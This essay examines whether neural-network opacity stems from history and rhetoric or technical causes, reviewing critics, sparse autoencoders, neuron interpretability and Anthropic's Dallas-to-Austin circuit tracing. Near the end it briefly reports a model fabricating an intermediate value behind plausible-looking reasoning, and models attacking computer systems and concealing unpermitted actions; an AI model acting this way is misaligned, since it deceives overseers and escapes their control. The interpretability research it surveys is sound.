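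Leone's evidence is a 2015 post on a Google blog. Two engineers and an intern had run an image classifier in reverse, altering a picture little by little until the network detected objects it had learned to recognise. A network trained on faces would detect them in clouds. Leone complains that the post begins as an investigation and ends as an art show, and compares the pictures to the robes of a Roman augur, which made guesswork about birds look like expertise. It is as if the inventors of a coffeemaker professed amazement at the coffee and analysed it, when they could have looked at the machine and the beans.

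The comparison fails because Google's engineers already had the machine and the beans. They could inspect the network's design, weights and training pictures, and they still wanted to know what each layer was doing. Secrecy can't explain why they were puzzled, though it can explain why outsiders couldn't check the work. The engineers also learned something from the images the network generated. Its dumbbells came with forearms attached, because the training photographs had always shown someone lifting them. Leone recounts this result but still says that we can learn nothing about the network's inner workings from the images. Leone does concede that some things about AI are still poorly understood.

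Sudmann draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same pictures. The network exaggerates features that people recognise, so it cannot be entirely mysterious, although it may respond to details that people ignore. Of all these critics, Sudmann addresses the technical claim most directly, asking whether deep learning is fundamentally opaque and concluding that the problem is real but less fundamental than people often claim.

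Sudmann is skeptical of proposed solutions such as LIME, a program that deletes or replaces words in a film review to see whether a network still classes the review as positive. It might find that "horrible" decided one classification and "Daniel Day Lewis" another. Sudmann thinks it an exaggeration to call this an explanation, because LIME picks out the words that mattered without showing how the network used them.

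Sudmann bases the more hopeful part of the argument on the fairly simple mathematics of neural networks and on the views of Roland Memisevic, chief scientist of a deep learning company. Memisevic says that researchers can record and measure everything in an artificial network, which they cannot do with a brain, and that they can discover, for instance, that certain ear shapes lead the network to mistake a dog for a cat. Memisevic has a commercial interest in saying so, but also admits that the interplay of so many units is hard to understand, because the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Lepage-Richer describes early trained networks in almost the same terms.

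## What interpretability research says about the claim

The thesis that history and rhetoric produce the opacity of neural networks combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The label "black box" has a history and serves somebody's interests.
2. Institutions hide more about their networks than they need to.
3. Engineers made networks hard to read through design choices that could have gone otherwise.
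4. No opacity would remain if secrecy and rhetoric disappeared.

The claims are listed from easiest to hardest to defend. Someone could accept the claims about labels, secrets and design and still expect a researcher with full access to a large model to be unable to make sense of it.

### Labels and secrets

Sudmann traced the label "black box" to wartime radar, and Campolo and Crawford used their idea of enchanted determinism to describe what people gain by sounding mystified. After this work, little remains to prove about the label. Lepage-Richer's evidence is less direct, because it concerns the picture of the network as a brain rather than the label itself.

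But a description can serve someone's interests and still be accurate, and some supporters of the opposite description also have a stake in it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can read most of the units in modern networks. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

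Secrecy does limit who can study a model, and researchers outside the leading companies mostly study those whose weights anyone can download. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed Goodfire's results but regretted that nobody knows whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished designs. The downloadable models show that publication is possible, although a company may have good reasons to avoid it, such as preventing misuse. On this point, Lepage-Richer cites technical reports that barely mention the people who prepared the data, which is evidence of omission more than concealment.

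The developers are puzzled too, as Google's engineers were by their image classifier. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of its own research, Anthropic admits that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Campolo and Crawford would rightly be wary of a company that describes its models this way, but Anthropic's researchers also published the results of trying to interpret one of them.

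### Six things in four units

Distributed representation is the hardest case for both sides because it is both a historical choice and a technical cause of opacity. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in their 1986 article on backpropagation that the regularities in a task "are captured by the interactions of these units" (quoted in Fazi 2021, *Beyond Human*). They presented this as an advantage over earlier and simpler learning methods. Other researchers at the time were building AI from symbols and explicit rules, so the field had an alternative.

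The choice makes the network harder to interpret. Suppose, for example, that a network with four hidden units has to represent six things, and does so by switching on two units for each.

| Thing in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Face | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Letter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

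On its own, unit 1 is confusing because it fires for cats, cars and trees, which have nothing obvious in common. The other units are just as confusing, but the pair of active units identifies the thing exactly. Using pairs also lets the network represent many more things than it has units, since 100 units contain 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 different pairs. The scheme fails when several things appear together. A cat and a letter switch on all four units, but so do a car and a boat, or a tree and a face. This kind of packing, which researchers call superposition, therefore works only if most things are absent most of the time.

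Nobody has the table for a trained network. Researchers try to recover it from recordings of the units' activity using a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each recording by adding up a few of them. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt recording and the total amount of the patterns used. In the example, a list with one pattern per unit would rebuild every recording perfectly but would use two patterns for each thing. A list of the six patterns in the table would use only one for each thing, so its penalty would be lower.

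On real models, autoencoders rebuild the activity only approximately. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a language model gets when its real activity at a single point is replaced with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually became about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so the list of features had left out something the model was using. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) gives a more basic reason for doubt, arguing that representation in these models is largely global and does not split into stable local parts.

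Lepage-Richer's account of the Canadian research institute helps explain why distributed representation won support and funding. Showing that the field could have taken a different path with little loss would also require evidence that a more readable kind of system could have done the same work, and Lepage-Richer offers none.

### One answer, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. In one test, they gave the model the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to finish, and it correctly added "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

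The researchers first built a stand-in for the model, using a method that Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* describes in full. The stand-in replaces many of the model's units with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. It copies the parts of the model that move information between words. Wherever the stand-in's activity differs from the model's, the researchers add an "error node", which they cannot interpret, to make up the difference.

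They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram in which each point is an active feature and each line shows how strongly one feature affects another. They removed the points and lines that contributed little, named the remaining features by looking at texts that activated them, and grouped similar ones by hand. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated others that push the model to name a capital. Together these led to "Austin". A more direct line also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was both reasoning in two steps and taking a shortcut.

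A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some of their measurements of how one feature affects another are less informative than they look, because the procedure guarantees part of the result, so the researchers rely most on changes in what the model writes.

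The method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms, and they call the "massive complexity" behind simple responses their most consistent finding. This is direct evidence against the claim that only secrecy and rhetoric prevent people from understanding these models. The researchers had the weights and faced no trade secrets, and a less mysterious vocabulary would not have helped them understand the remaining prompts.

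Given the same sentence, an explainable AI program like LIME, which deletes words to see how the output changes, would probably report that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered. That is a sensible reason for the answer, but it does not show whether the model reasoned through Texas or relied on memory. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that the kind of opacity involved has forced explainable AI to put readable explanations ahead of complete or even realistic ones. A model's own account can also mislead. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the model worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, though its written steps looked like ordinary reasoning.

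### Neurons that turned out to be readable

The best evidence that design choices made networks opaque comes from Cammarata's essay. Early interpretability research relied heavily on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. People could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. The result held over a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

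People didn't make InceptionV1 unreadable on purpose, and they adopted the later improvements for reasons other than clarity. This fits a historical account quite well, since some of the opacity came from how people built networks at the time.

Cammarata also blames poor tools. One neuron in a language model responded to the Titanic and seemed to have several unrelated jobs. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

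*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata wrote with colleagues at Goodfire, supports the essay. It reports that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will fire. In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity increased the model's error by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and its output explains the connection, since it contributes the word "John" each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

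These results weaken the view that representation in deep networks does not split into local parts. They also reveal a historical cause of opacity that Lepage-Richer's work does not cover. For several years, people failed to understand networks partly because a theory discouraged them from trying. Researchers believed that superposition tangled the neurons hopelessly, so many stopped studying neurons and built second models instead. Cammarata, who helped spread this belief by co-discovering the standard example of superposition in 2019, now thinks they misread it. The episode resembles the dispute between Golgi and Cajal, who saw different things in the same stain. Better images settled that dispute, and a new description would not have been enough in either case.

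Understanding every neuron would not be enough to understand a network, because someone would still have to work out how millions of them combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained for the task.

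Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team now prefers research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss something. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and researchers need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams evidently considered other work more urgent, but neither decision shows that full understanding is impossible.

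### Size, training and translation

Philosophers disagree about what would keep a network opaque to people who had full access to it. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how the data produced its weights. To find what causes opacity, Søgaard takes a model that anyone can read, such as a short list of if-then rules, adds one typical property of deep networks, and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

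Deep learning models are opaque because of their size. If a program classifies a short film review as positive, someone can explain that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. With many thousands of words, nobody could keep the reasons in mind. By this standard, even a house-price formula with ten thousand named terms is opaque. Nonlinearity does not make a model opaque, because if-then rules are also nonlinear and people can understand them. Nor do hidden quantities that have no direct counterpart in the input, because people understand mass as volume multiplied by density.

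Training-opacity arises instead because a network learns from small batches of data in a random order, which is usually not recorded, and a different order can lead to different weights. Even a network with two weights can be opaque in this sense. Institutions could reduce this opacity by keeping better records, including records of the data workers Lepage-Richer looked for. The opacity that comes from size is also partly institutional, since companies chose to build enormous models, but it also depends on how many numbers a person can think about at once, which institutions don't control.

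Søgaard asks whether someone can grasp the reasons for a network's output, while Cammarata mostly asks whether each neuron has a meaning. A large network could meet Cammarata's standard but not Søgaard's, so Søgaard's conclusion need not contradict Cammarata's finding that networks stay readable as they grow. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) is devoted to this kind of confusion over the word "opacity".

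Fazi doubts that people could ever put such computation in human terms. A person may recognise a handwritten zero as an upright oval, but a network detects patterns of lighter and darker pixels that nobody would have thought of. She calls human and machine abstraction incommensurable because people and machines share no experience that could provide a common standard of measurement. She agrees that social studies of technology can explain whose interests and values shape its effects, but she considers the black box "first of all, a technical condition" and thinks researchers who open it may find "nothing to translate". Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand.

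The Dallas experiment is a problem for Fazi. Researchers described a step in the computation with an ordinary word, "Texas", changed that step, and got the answer they had predicted from the description. She could reply that they found only the steps they already had words for and left everything else in the error nodes. Successes like this can't rule that out on their own. But people can describe a much larger share of neurons than they could in 2023, so much of what looked untranslatable was probably just unfamiliar.

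### Explanations for whom

A historian can accept all these results and still point out that institutions decide what counts as an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues relied on their own satisfaction when they said they understood a quarter of their prompts. They also found the raw graphs of little use until they had built an interactive display, and they call interpretability "ultimately a human project". An engineer might be content with the graph for Dallas. Someone refused a bank loan needs to know what to change before applying again, and a court may need to know whether the bank broke the law. A network could be clear enough for one of them and opaque to the others, and laws and employers strongly influence whose needs come first.

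This is the best version of the historical argument, and Lepage-Richer's work supports it well. McCulloch's trial set aside the patients' own accounts of their illness, and the Canadian institute came to judge its researchers by their partnerships. Anthropic's change of priorities also fits Lepage-Richer's phrase "manage, more than explain", since a team can catch a model misbehaving without understanding most of what it does.

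Researchers choose the standard, but their choice does not determine whether a network meets it. Anthropic's researchers decided to look for a representation of Texas, what to call the features they found and what would count as success. The model could still have failed their test by answering "Austin" after they replaced the Texas features with California ones.
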